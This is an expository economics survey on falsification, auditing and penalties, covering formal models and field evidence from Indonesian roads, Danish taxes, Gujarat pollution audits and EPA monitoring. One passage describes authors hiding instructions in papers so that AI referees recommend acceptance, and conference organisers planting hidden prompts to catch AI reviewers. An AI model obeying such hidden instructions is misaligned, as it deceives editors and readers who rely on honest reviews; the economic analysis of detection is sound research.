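Discounts for confessing can also save what offenders would otherwise spend on hiding. Someone who would spend 10 on hiding and still expect to lose 30 in fines will confess if the discounted fine is below 40. The enforcer can collect the 10 that would have been spent on hiding, and the offender is no worse off.

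It is harder to get a confession from a factory that has already obtained a permit by faking and would have to give it up. A factory fakes only if it expects to lose less than B − k from audits, but if it confesses, it loses all of B for certain. Even with no further penalty for confessing, it would rather risk an audit, unless it has since learned that an audit is more likely than it thought. The regulator must either get the confession before it awards the permit or let factories that confess keep part of the permit's value. Kaplow and Shavell's model avoids this problem because offenders who confess keep their gain.

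### When software looks for violations

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows that software may do little good if firms can keep changing what they do, even though it can examine far more reports than human auditors can. In the paper's model, a firm that the regulator has caught and punished can pay to redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator must then detect the new version.

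In a simplified example, a firm earns 10 a month from a harmful practice and pays 20 each time the regulator catches it. Once caught, it can stop or spend 15 to redesign the practice. Redesigning is profitable if the new version goes undetected for more than 3.5 months, because it then earns more than the 35 that the redesign and the next fine cost. If detection takes between 2 and 3.5 months, the firm starts the practice but stops once caught. If detection takes less than 2 months, it never starts.

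A regulator that uses AI to cut the detection time from twelve months to four therefore goes from one case a year to three without preventing any harm, because the firm pays the extra fines and carries on. The firm stops after the first fine only if detection takes less than 3.5 months. Jin and colleagues also find such a threshold in their model, and it becomes stricter if the firm also has AI that makes redesigning cheaper. If AI reduced the cost of a redesign in the example from 15 to 5, the regulator would have to detect each version in less than 2.5 months.

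A law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, applies the argument to firms that use algorithms to fix prices or exclude competitors. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a new form of a known violation. It also predicts the same problem with phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the law is clearer but offenders constantly change their methods.

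False alarms add further to the regulator's workload if people must review every case the software flags. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 reports are false, and the software flags 80% of the false reports and 2% of the true ones. If the staff can review only 150 of the 278 flagged reports, chosen at random, they find about 43 false ones. If the regulator makes the software more sensitive, so that it flags 95% of false reports but also 10% of true ones, it flags 1,085 reports. The staff can still review only 150, and now find about 13 false ones.

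The software detects fraud better, but a faker's chance of punishment has fallen from 43% to 13%. With the factory example's costs and reviewers who make no mistakes, the penalty needed to make improving as attractive as faking rises from about 27 to about 319. Jin and colleagues conclude that when the staff have no time to spare, the software's false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

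More detection can also be harmful because it removes information. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) considers scientists who hide instructions in their papers telling an AI referee to recommend acceptance. In the model, human referees can write their own reviews or leave the work to an AI. If AI reviews take little effort but are poor, referees may delegate everything, and the market for papers collapses because the reviews no longer separate good papers from bad. A moderate chance of detecting hidden instructions can prevent this collapse. Only scientists with weak papers then take the risk, so finding an instruction reveals that the paper is weak. This leads referees to write some reviews themselves.

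Authors with weak papers have more to gain from manipulation. Suppose a good paper has an 80% chance of acceptance without manipulation and a weak one has a 20% chance. Hidden instructions guarantee acceptance unless someone detects them, in which case the journal rejects the paper. If the chance of detection is below 20%, all authors manipulate, so finding an instruction reveals nothing about the paper's quality. If it is above 80%, nobody manipulates. Between these figures, only authors with weak papers do.

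This supports moderate detection only while AI reviews are poor. Gans finds that when their quality is medium or high, detection of manipulation should be as reliable as possible, because referees can then safely leave all the reviewing to the AI.

The argument also assumes that the author put the instruction there. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, inserted hidden prompts into papers to catch reviewers who were using AI. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' version of her own paper. Another researcher feared that reviewers who didn't know where the prompts came from were rejecting papers because of them. The organisers told reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise individual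 papers.

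## What if falsification comes in degrees and takes effort of its own?

A scientific paper either contains a hidden instruction or doesn't, and the factory in the running example either fakes its report or tells the truth. In many other cases, agents choose how much to falsify, and a larger distortion takes more work. A policyholder who pads an insurance claim may need a receipt for every invented item. The survey *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* presents models of such costly falsification as one of the two main approaches to the subject, alongside costly state verification.

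### Paying for a score

Suppose the regulator now pays the factory b for every unit by which its reported emissions fall. The factory can lower the reported figure by e through genuine effort and by m through manipulating the meter, and the regulator sees only the total, e + m. Effort costs γe²/2 and manipulation costs κm²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the one before. The factory earns

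b(e + m) − γe²/2 − κm²/2.

It keeps cutting emissions until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when γe = b. It keeps manipulating until κm = b. Therefore

e = b/γ and m = b/κ.

Higher pay raises genuine effort and manipulation in the same proportion. Since the first bit of manipulation costs almost nothing, the factory manipulates a little at any positive rate of pay. In the yes-or-no model, the factory did not fake if the prize was too small to justify the fixed cost.

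Suppose a unit of real reduction is worth 1 to the regulator and a unit of manipulation is worth nothing. The regulator can also pay or charge the factory a fixed sum, and sets it so that the factory is just willing to take part. The regulator therefore ends up bearing all the factory's costs, including the cost of manipulation. Its net gain is e − γe²/2 − κm²/2, or

b/γ − b²/2γ − b²/2κ,

which is largest when

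b = κ/(γ + κ).

With γ = 1, this gives:

| Cost of manipulation, κ | Best rate of pay, b | Real reduction, e | Manipulation, m | Reported reduction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |

The factory reports the same reduction in every row, although the real reduction ranges from 1 to 0.2. If the regulator overlooked manipulation and paid 1 per unit when κ is 0.25, the factory would report a reduction of 5, of which 4 would be fake, and the regulator would lose 1.5. At that κ, any rate above 0.4 is worse than paying nothing for the score.

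Comparing factories is harder still. At a rate of 0.5, a factory with κ = 4 and one with κ = 0.25 each cut emissions by 0.5, but they report cuts of 0.625 and 2.5. The second factory looks four times as good only because its meter is easier to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik have studied scores of this kind. According to *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), they find that information about agents' ability to game a score crowds out information about what the score should measure.

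Now suppose the regulator audits with probability p, measures any manipulation exactly and charges a fine of F per unit. Each unit of manipulation then brings the factory b − pF on average, so m falls to (b − pF)/κ, and manipulation stops once pF reaches b. With b = 0.2, a 10% audit probability and a fine of 2 per unit are enough to stop it.

With this fine, however, the regulator gains by paying more. Its best rate is now 0.36, at which the factory cuts emissions by 0.36 and fakes another 0.64. With a fine of 5, the best rate is 0.6 and manipulation falls to 0.4. The regulator can pay 1 per unit and see no manipulation only when the fine reaches 10, so that the expected fine equals the full value of a real unit. Better enforcement may therefore lead mainly to stronger incentives, while a good deal of manipulation continues.

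Random errors in the score lower the best rate further if the factory's owner dislikes risk, because they make the owner's income uncertain. If r measures the owner's risk aversion and σ² the variance of the error, the best rate without a fine is

b = 1 / (1 + γ/κ + γrσ²).

This extends the standard formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which has no γ/κ term. They remark in a footnote that manipulation could replace random error and lead to exactly the same incentives, and here 1/κ plays the same part as rσ². With γ = 1 and κ = 4, raising rσ² from 0 to 0.25 lowers the best rate from 0.8 to 0.67. With κ = 0.25, the same increase lowers it only from 0.2 to 0.19, because manipulation has already made strong incentives not worthwhile.

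Pay in proportion to the score is convenient to model, and Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that it is also the best contract in their model with random errors if the agent keeps adjusting effort over time and can see the results build up.

### Neglecting a task and faking a result

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly studied work that nobody measures. A homeowner can measure how quickly a building contractor finishes, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, doesn't mind how time is divided between speed and the unmeasured work, and produces nothing of value if no time goes into the unmeasured work. Even a small bonus for speed then moves all the contractor's time to speed. The best linear contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

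Usually the tasks compete less for the teacher's time. Suppose each extra hour a risk-neutral teacher spends on tested skills takes half an hour away from untested ones, and an hour on either is worth 1. The extra hour then adds only 0.5, and by Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula the best bonus is also 0.5. If teaching tested skills made untested ones easier to teach, so that each extra hour on the tested skills led to another half-hour on the untested ones, the best bonus would be 1.5.

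Effort can be misdirected even when there is only one task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that pay based on something other than the principal's own objective generally fails to produce the ideal effort, even from a risk-neutral agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that the agent in Baker's model exerts effort in the wrong circumstances. Suppose an hour spent maintaining the filters reduces real pollution by 1.5 and the meter reading by 0.5 on half of all days, and reduces them by 0.5 and 1.5 on the other half, so that the meter is right on average. If e hours of maintenance cost e²/2, the best rate of pay is only 0.6 per unit of measured reduction, and the factory does 0.3 hours on the days when maintenance matters most and 0.9 hours on the days when it matters least. The average net gain is 0.225, compared with 0.625 if the regulator could pay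 for real reductions.

Neglect and falsification both make a score a poor guide, but they need different remedies. A teacher who drops creative writing for test practice does improve the class's basic skills. An audit would find no false scores, so a penalty for false reports would not affect this teacher. The school could pay less for test scores or find a way to assess writing. It could also assign the measured and unmeasured subjects to different teachers and offer strong incentives only for the measured ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend in their analysis of job design.

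Splitting the job wouldn't stop teachers from giving away the answers, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the case to illustrate how testing distorts teaching, but it is plain falsification, which an audit can detect and a penalty can deter.

Teaching to the test lies between falsification and genuine effort. Perez-Richet and Skreta count it as falsifying students' ability, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom treat it as a shift of effort towards skills that have some value. In the linear model, the difference is whether a unit of m is worth nothing or just less than a unit of e. If a unit of m were worth half as much as a unit of e, the best rate of pay at κ = 0.25 would be 0.6 instead of 0.2.

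### Contracts that leave room for falsification

In the linear model without fines, only a rate of zero prevents all manipulation, but at that rate the factory also does no real work. Lacker and Weinberg found a similar conflict between honesty and insurance. In their model, a risk-averse person with an uncertain income shares the risk with a risk-neutral partner, paying the partner more when income is high. The partner can see the person's income, but the person can falsify it at a cost.

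If hiding a unit of income costs 0.3, the contract can take up to 0.3 of each extra unit without giving the person a reason to hide it. Lacker and Weinberg look for the best contract that never makes falsification worthwhile. For a broad class of falsification costs, the person pays a fixed amount at low incomes and, above a certain level, also pays only part of each further unit.

A contract that tolerates some falsification can be better still. Suppose hiding h units costs h²/8. Hiding the first bit of income costs almost nothing, so only a fixed payment would keep the person honest, and that provides no insurance. Suppose also that the person would give up 2 units a year to be rid of all risk. If the partner takes half of reported income in return for a fixed sum, the remaining risk is equivalent to losing a quarter as much, or 0.5. The person hides 2 units every year, which costs another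 0.5. Risk and falsification together cost 1 a year, compared with 2 under a fixed payment. The partner expects the hiding and sets the fixed sum to allow for it.

In this example, the person hides the same amount at every income. Lacker and Weinberg show that the best contract of any kind involves no falsification at the highest incomes, and they find simple conditions under which it involves none at any income.

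*Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) applies the idea to firms that inflate the costs they charge to a regulator. The regulator sees the total cost but not how much of it is padding. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost 60 or 100, only the firm knows which, and inflating the reported cost by x costs the firm x²/200. A fixed price would remove any reason to pad, but it would have to be 100 to ensure the job gets done, which would leave a low-cost firm with a profit of 40.

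The regulator can save money by paying less to a firm that reports a low cost. If it pays 100 for a reported cost of 100, a firm with a true cost of 60 could inflate its report by 40. The falsification would cost the firm 8 and leave it a profit of 32. To get a truthful report from that firm, the regulator must therefore pay it 92, which brings the average payment to 96.

The regulator saves more by making the high-cost firm exaggerate. Suppose it pays 108, but only for a reported cost of 140. The high-cost firm inflates its costs by 40, which costs it 8, and breaks even. The low-cost firm would have to inflate its costs by 80 to report 140. This would cost it 32 and leave a profit of only 16, so the regulator can now pay it 76 to report truthfully. The average payment falls to 92. The regulator knows that every reported cost of 140 is false, but it accepts the report because the low-cost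 firm would have to spend more to make it.

Bougheas and Worrall prove that high-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones under the best scheme. But if the regulator can pay for an audit that reveals true costs, it audits the firms that report high costs, and only low-cost firms pad. They conclude that evidence of padding does not by itself show that a firm broke its contract, since the contract may have allowed for it.

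### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Neither the partner nor the regulator in these examples is fooled. Kartik finds the same in a model of communication without a contract. A sender knows a fact and wants the receiver to think it more favourable than it is. Lying has a direct downside for the sender, and each further bit of exaggeration adds more to it than the last. Nearly every sender exaggerates anyway, and the receiver discounts the claim.

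If every sender adds 10 points to a score out of 100, readers subtract 10, so the exaggeration takes effort but misleads no one. Senders can't escape this by being honest, because readers would take a truthful claim of 70 for a 60.

Information does get lost at the top of the scale. People with true scores above 90 can't add a full 10 points, so they may all claim 100, and readers can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some of this bunching remains however costly lying is, as long as there is a highest possible claim. Reports approach the truth as the cost of lying becomes very large, while a cost near zero leads to extremely inflated claims and many more senders bunching together. These results apply to a class of equilibria that Kartik selects with a further condition on readers' beliefs, and they assume that readers know how costly lying is. If senders differed in this cost, as the two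 factories with different values of κ did, readers would not know how much to subtract.

### Managers who correct unlucky reports

Povel and Strobl (2023), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, go further and argue that a company's board may want managers to manipulate reports even when it could prevent this for free. In their model, a manager's hard work raises the chance of a high profit. Before the profit is known, the accounting system produces a report, which may be wrong. The manager sees it first and can, with some effort, turn a bad report into a good one. The board decides how much effort this takes, for example by setting the strictness of its internal controls, and can base the manager's pay on both the report and the eventual profit.

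Suppose hard work raises the chance of a high profit from 20% to 80%, and the early report is right 80% of the time. The board wants managers to work hard when the effort costs them 6 or less. If it rules out manipulation, it can do no better than ignore the report and pay 10 for a high profit. Managers then earn 8 on average if they work hard and 2 if they don't.

The alternative is to pay about 9.66 only if the report is good and the profit is high, and to set the cost of manipulation at about 0.57. After a bad report, a hard-working manager still has a 50% chance of a high profit, so correcting the report is worth about 4.83. An idle manager's chance is only 6%, so correcting the report is worth about 0.57, which only covers the cost. So only hard-working managers correct bad reports. The chance of a good report followed by a high profit rises from 64% to 80% for hard workers and stays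 at 16% for idle managers. Because this outcome is now better evidence of hard work, average pay falls to 7.73 for hard workers and 1.55 for idle managers.

These figures assume that manipulation does the company no harm. Povel and Strobl allow for harm by assuming that manipulation sometimes turns a high profit into a low one. They prove that selective manipulation always reduces the manager's expected pay but is better for shareholders only if the harm is small and hard work is only moderately productive. When hard work is very productive, the board wants most managers to work hard, so most bad reports would lead to manipulation and the total harm would be large.

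The pay scheme must reward the combination of a good report and a high profit. With separate bonuses for each, an idle manager would gain as much from a better report as a hardworking one. The result also depends on the assumption that an honest report contains no information about the manager's effort beyond what the profit later reveals. Under that assumption, the board loses nothing by giving up honest reports.

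Other economists have usually treated earnings manipulation as an unavoidable side effect of incentive pay, as it is in the linear model. Povel and Strobl think their account fits how some executives talk about manipulation. They cite a memoir by Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who was pleased when managers offered to find extra millions in their own divisions to cover an unexpected shortfall of $350 million.

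### Designing a test for agents who can cheat

Perez-Richet and Skreta use the same principle to design pass-or-fail tests. Their main example is emissions testing, where car-makers have installed "defeat devices", software that reduces a car's emissions only during tests. In the model, approval is worth 1 to the maker. A car's quality is the amount by which its emissions are below the legal limit, so the regulator wants to approve cars with a quality of 0 or more. The maker can secretly make a car test better than it is, and larger distortions cost more.

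Suppose cars' quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and raising a car's test result by d costs 2d/(1 + d). If the regulator approves every car that tests at 0 or above, makers will fake the results of cars up to 1 unit below that threshold, because faking costs less than approval is worth. A third of approved cars are then too dirty.

The regulator can avoid this by requiring a result of 1. A car over the limit would then need more than 1 unit of faking, which costs more than approval is worth, so its maker doesn't fake the result. A clean car with a quality between 0 and 1 needs less than 1 unit, so its maker fakes the result and the car passes. The regulator therefore approves every clean car and rejects every dirty one. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". But half of all clean cars pass only through faking, which costs their makers about 0.61 on average.

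When faking is cheaper, no test can separate the cars perfectly. The table shows the best test if raising a result by d costs γd/(1 + d):

| Cost of faking, γ | Result required | Clean cars approved | Cars just over the limit approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | no useful test | 0% | 0% |

At γ = 1.3, makers of cars up to 1.33 units over the limit would be tempted to cheat even under the strictest possible standard. The regulator prevents this by giving their cars a small chance of approval on an honest result. At γ = 1, approving every clean car would require giving even the dirtiest cars such a chance, so the regulator approves only 80% of clean cars. If faking takes no effort, test results provide no information, and the regulator rejects every car because the average car is over the limit.

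Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that tests of this form are the best possible under two main conditions on costs. The first is that, for a car exactly at the limit, faking the best possible result costs at least as much as faking the worst, or at least as much as approval is worth. The second is that one large exaggeration costs no more than reaching the same exaggeration in two steps. The linear model's quadratic cost violates the second condition, because doubling the manipulation quadruples its cost. The regulator must also know the costs and commit to the test, but it gains nothing more by committing in advance to an approval rule.

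In an earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) point out that relying on honest makers to cheat may impose a large cost on them, and that widespread cheating can harm society in other ways. They therefore also work out the best test that gives nobody a reason to falsify. Makers are better off under this test, but the regulator's decisions are less accurate.

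A regulator that can see how much falsification occurs has another option, even if it can't tell which results are false. Suppose a maker has 40 clean cars and 60 dirty ones, can fake results for free, and knows that the regulator will approve any grade if at least half the cars with that grade are clean. Under a pass-or-fail test, the maker can fake passes for 40 dirty cars. The regulator approves all 80 cars that pass, and does no better than if it had rejected every car.

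Now suppose the test has three grades. It gives A to half the clean cars, B to the other half and to a third of the dirty cars, and C to the rest. Without falsification, the regulator approves the 20 cars with an A and the 40 with a B. If the maker passes off any dirty car as clean, a car with a B becomes more likely to be dirty than clean, and the regulator rejects every car with a B. The maker could then get at most 40 cars approved instead of 60, so it does better not to cheat. If the regulator gains 1 from each clean car it approves and loses 1 from each dirty one, its net gain is 20, half of what it would gain from knowing the truth. Skreta and Perez-Richet prove that with two types of car, the best test always secures at least half.

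Some agencies could also ask applicants about things that no score measures, such as their tastes or needs. Applicants can misstate these without effort, whereas falsifying a score takes effort, as when parents give a false address to get a school place or doctors escalate a patient's treatment to move them up a transplant list. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft, study when the agency can ignore the effortless statements and publish a rule that depends only on the scores people submit. Their key condition is that, under the scheme this rule replaces, the agency never tells applicants to submit a randomly chosen score. This holds automatically if the agency insists that everyone submit their true score. They find that in several standard cases the best approval rule depends on scores alone, even though some applicants then put effort into falsifying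 them.

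## Do people and firms respond as the models predict?

The models' predictions are hard to test because a successful fake looks the same as an honest good result in official records. Researchers therefore have to measure the truth independently and compare it with what was reported. They have dug up roads, audited thousands of tax returns, remeasured factories' pollution and used satellites to study the air over American cities.

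Tests of these models also need to separate cause from effect. Ehrlich (1996) reports in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* that between 1960 and 1991, the chance that a reported serious crime in the US led to state prison fell from 2.8% to 0.8%, while the rate of such crimes tripled. This pattern is consistent with deterrence, but the rise in crime could itself have lowered the chance of prison by giving the police and courts more cases than they could handle. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who faces more audits.

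### Auditing every road

Indonesian villages that receive public money for a road must account for all of it, so officials who steal some have to report materials or labour that they never paid for. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads, typically with about $8,800 each. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Olken chose some subdistricts at random, and officials in the 283 study villages there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

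When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each to measure the sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors asked about prices and wages. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit, which is about 30% lower. Officials overstated quantities but reported prices accurately, presumably because an auditor can check the price of gravel more easily than how much of it is in a road.

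Tidier bookkeeping could explain the fall, so Olken compared real and reported spending with budgets that villages had fixed before they heard about the audits. The fall seems to have come from higher real spending on materials and labour, though this result is not statistically significant.

The effect is in the direction the models predict, but it is smaller than one might expect from a 25-fold increase in the audit probability. In the factory example, a regulator that audits 4% of reports needs a penalty of about 1,663 to make improving as attractive as faking. If it audits every report, it needs no penalty, because the risk of losing the permit is enough.

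Olken's explanation is that punishment was unlikely even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were missing receipts or neglected procedures, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main threat was that auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In the model's terms, the audit probability was 100% but the detection rate was low. If audits exposed only 5% of false reports and never rejected a true one, the factory's regulator would need a penalty of 1,000 even if it audited everyone.

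Audits had the largest effect where village heads faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages. The model predicts this pattern, but Olken did not randomize which village heads faced an election.

Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. They may have done this instead of stealing, or they may have wanted a better road and hired people they trusted.

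Olken also tried to make villagers into auditors by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and statistically insignificant. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials, and materials make up about three quarters of spending.

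The audit result's main weakness is its imprecision. The estimated reduction for the roads alone is 8.5 percentage points in the simplest comparison and 4.8 in one limited to similar groups of subdistricts. The share of money missing also depends on how much sand and rock honest builders lose, which Olken estimated by building four short test roads.

### Income that someone else reports

Sandmo argued that most people pay their tax despite rare audits partly because employers report their wages to the authorities. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this explanation on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

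Audits in Denmark found that people had hidden about 40% of the income that only they reported, but just 0.3% or so of the income that third parties such as employers and banks also reported. Third parties report about 95% of Danish income, so overall evasion is little more than 2%. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on the rest, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

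The official audit rate is a poor guide to most taxpayers' risk of being caught. If a worker omits a salary that the employer has already reported, a computer can detect the omission without an audit by comparing the worker's return with the employer's report. The chance of discovery is close to 100 per cent for wages but may be a few per cent for cash earnings.

The taxpayer in the earlier example of Sandmo's model would hide everything if the risk of an audit were a few per cent, but Danes declared about 60% of the income that nobody else reported. Some of this difference may arise because auditors can't find cash payments that left no trace, which makes the declared share look higher than it is. Some people may also overestimate the risk of an audit or dislike lying, as Sandmo suggested.

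### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Third-party reports are useful only if the third party has no reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have an auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, but each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

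Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees under the usual system. Measuring the pollution properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of audits had falsely shown a reading within the legal limit. For these plants, the cost of faking was in effect negative, because a false report was cheaper than a true one.

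The researchers changed four things for about half the plants:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, without telling auditors which ones.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

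False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. In practice, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report exposed these plants to the most severe punishment.

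This comparison is the most direct test of whether better verification produces genuine effort or only different reports. Plants under both systems faced the same annual audits and legal penalties. The main difference was the detection rate, and plants responded by improving their actual results, as the baseline condition predicts when improvement is affordable.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

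### Checks on a published calendar

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the day and turn them off afterwards. Firms can do this whenever a check is predictable. Suppose running the filters costs a factory 10 a day and a dirty reading costs it 100. If the regulator measures on one random day in six, a dirty day costs the factory about 17 on average, more than the filters do, so it runs them every day. If the regulator publishes its calendar, the factory runs them only on measurement days.

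For years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a calendar of the days on which it would monitor air pollution. To save money, many of its sites measured fine particles in the air only one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays.

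The average is small because most places had little to gain. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap when the county's air had recently been clean, or around sites that measured every day. After a site closed, pollution rose on what would have been its monitoring days and hardly changed on other days. People had therefore been cutting pollution on monitoring days, not just moving it to other days.

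The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory would gain little by cutting its pollution for a day. Local governments have more at stake, since a county that breaks the limit can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that on monitored days, local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. However, the satellite data cannot show who reduced pollution, and the warnings explain only part of the difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

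The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days around sites that operated one day in three, while the result for sites operating one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear gap at sites operating one day in six and an insignificant one, below 0.3%, at sites operating one day in three. In both analyses, some places had cleaner air on monitored days, but they differ on which schedules are easiest to exploit. The newer pollution estimates also draw partly on readings from the monitoring sites themselves, so they are not a fully independent check.

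The gap in air quality between monitored and unmonitored days can change a county's legal status. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% were recorded as compliant but would have breached the limit if inspectors had counted those days.

Local agencies also run the monitors, and could switch them off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found clusters of monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas that recorded less often on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. The EPA's analysis of data from 2002 to 2018 found that 79 of 1,343 sites for fine particles were offline disproportionately often on high-pollution days. Machines may fail more often in dirty air, but an agency that fears a bad reading also has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

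The EPA has agreed to stop publishing the monitoring calendar and to send it only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This makes it harder for factories to time their emissions. The change may achieve less if local governments coordinate the reductions, as Zou suspects, because their own agencies will still know the dates. The EPA also agreed to screen for suspicious sites using independent measurements of pollution, which would not depend on keeping the dates secret.

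### Certainty against severity

None of these experiments randomly varied the size of the penalty. Most evidence on whether severe punishment can replace frequent detection comes from ordinary crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this evidence in a 2013 essay. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of that essay for US lawmakers, gives as its first conclusion that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." Nagin's 2017 review of research since the 1960s and five leading recent studies reached the same conclusion, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

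Raising penalties to make up for fewer audits, as Becker suggested, therefore works less well than the formula implies. One reason is that an offender who is caught may lose a job or the respect of friends and family, whatever the sentence. Like the loss of the permit in the factory example, these losses make offenders respond more to the chance of detection than to the penalty.

The National Institute of Justice points out that offenders may also know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A heavier sentence can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it, but people may notice more police on the street. Delay also weakens the deterrent effect of a severe penalty. Eide notes that the gains from crime often come immediately, while the punishment comes later, possibly over many years. For someone who values each year's money a sixth less than the previous year's, a penalty of 605 in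 five years is equivalent to one of about 243 today.

Much of the research on severity concerns prison sentences that were already long, where extra years may add little. Raising a fine from 100 to 600 is different, so this research does not show that fines for false reports hardly matter. The strongest responses came from officials facing elections in Indonesia and plants facing the harshest penalties in Gujarat, which suggests that severity matters when detection is likely. This evidence is weaker than the randomised results because the groups compared may have differed in other ways.

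### Lying when nobody can check

If there are no audits and faking costs nothing, the models predict that everyone will report the best possible result. Experimenters test this by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them more the higher the number they report. Nobody can know whether a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of people report a six, some of them must have lied.

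*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the die paid one dollar per point, honest reports would pay $3.50 on average and always reporting a six would pay $6. The average payment would then be about $4.13, the same as if one person in four reported a six whatever they rolled and everyone else told the truth.

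Some people lie by less than they could, for instance by claiming a five when a six would pay only slightly more. New experiments testing several explanations led researchers to conclude that people care about both being honest and appearing honest. A five looks less suspicious than a six. Someone who only disliked lying would have little reason to stop at five, unless bigger lies felt worse.

In experiments, raising the payment as much as 500-fold did not lead people to lie more. This is hard to reconcile with the baseline model, which treats aversion to lying as part of a fixed cost, k, that a large enough prize should outweigh. The aversion must therefore grow with the stakes, at least over the range tested.

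That range stops far below the value of a pollution permit or a village's road budget. Participants also could not improve their rolls by working harder, so the experiments measure aversion to falsification but not the choice between falsification and effort. People who dislike lying can also avoid jobs that reward it. In Gujarat, the 29% of audits that were false came from auditors whose income depended on what they reported. The old system there favoured auditors who would write a lenient report cheaply, and may have driven scrupulous ones out of business.

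### Where the size of the response goes wrong

More audits reduced theft in Indonesia, more accurate ones reduced pollution in Gujarat, and checks on known dates produced cleaner air mainly on those dates. All three responses are in the direction the models predict. The effect of tax rates may be an exception. Yitzhaki's version of the tax model predicts that higher rates reduce evasion, but Kleven and colleagues found that higher marginal rates slightly increased it.

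The models are worse at predicting how much people respond. They describe an agent who switches from faking to improving at one penalty, but a population rarely switches all at once. Ehrlich explains that people differ in how much they must gain before committing a crime. So even if each person switches abruptly, an increase in the expected penalty changes the minds of only those close to their own threshold.

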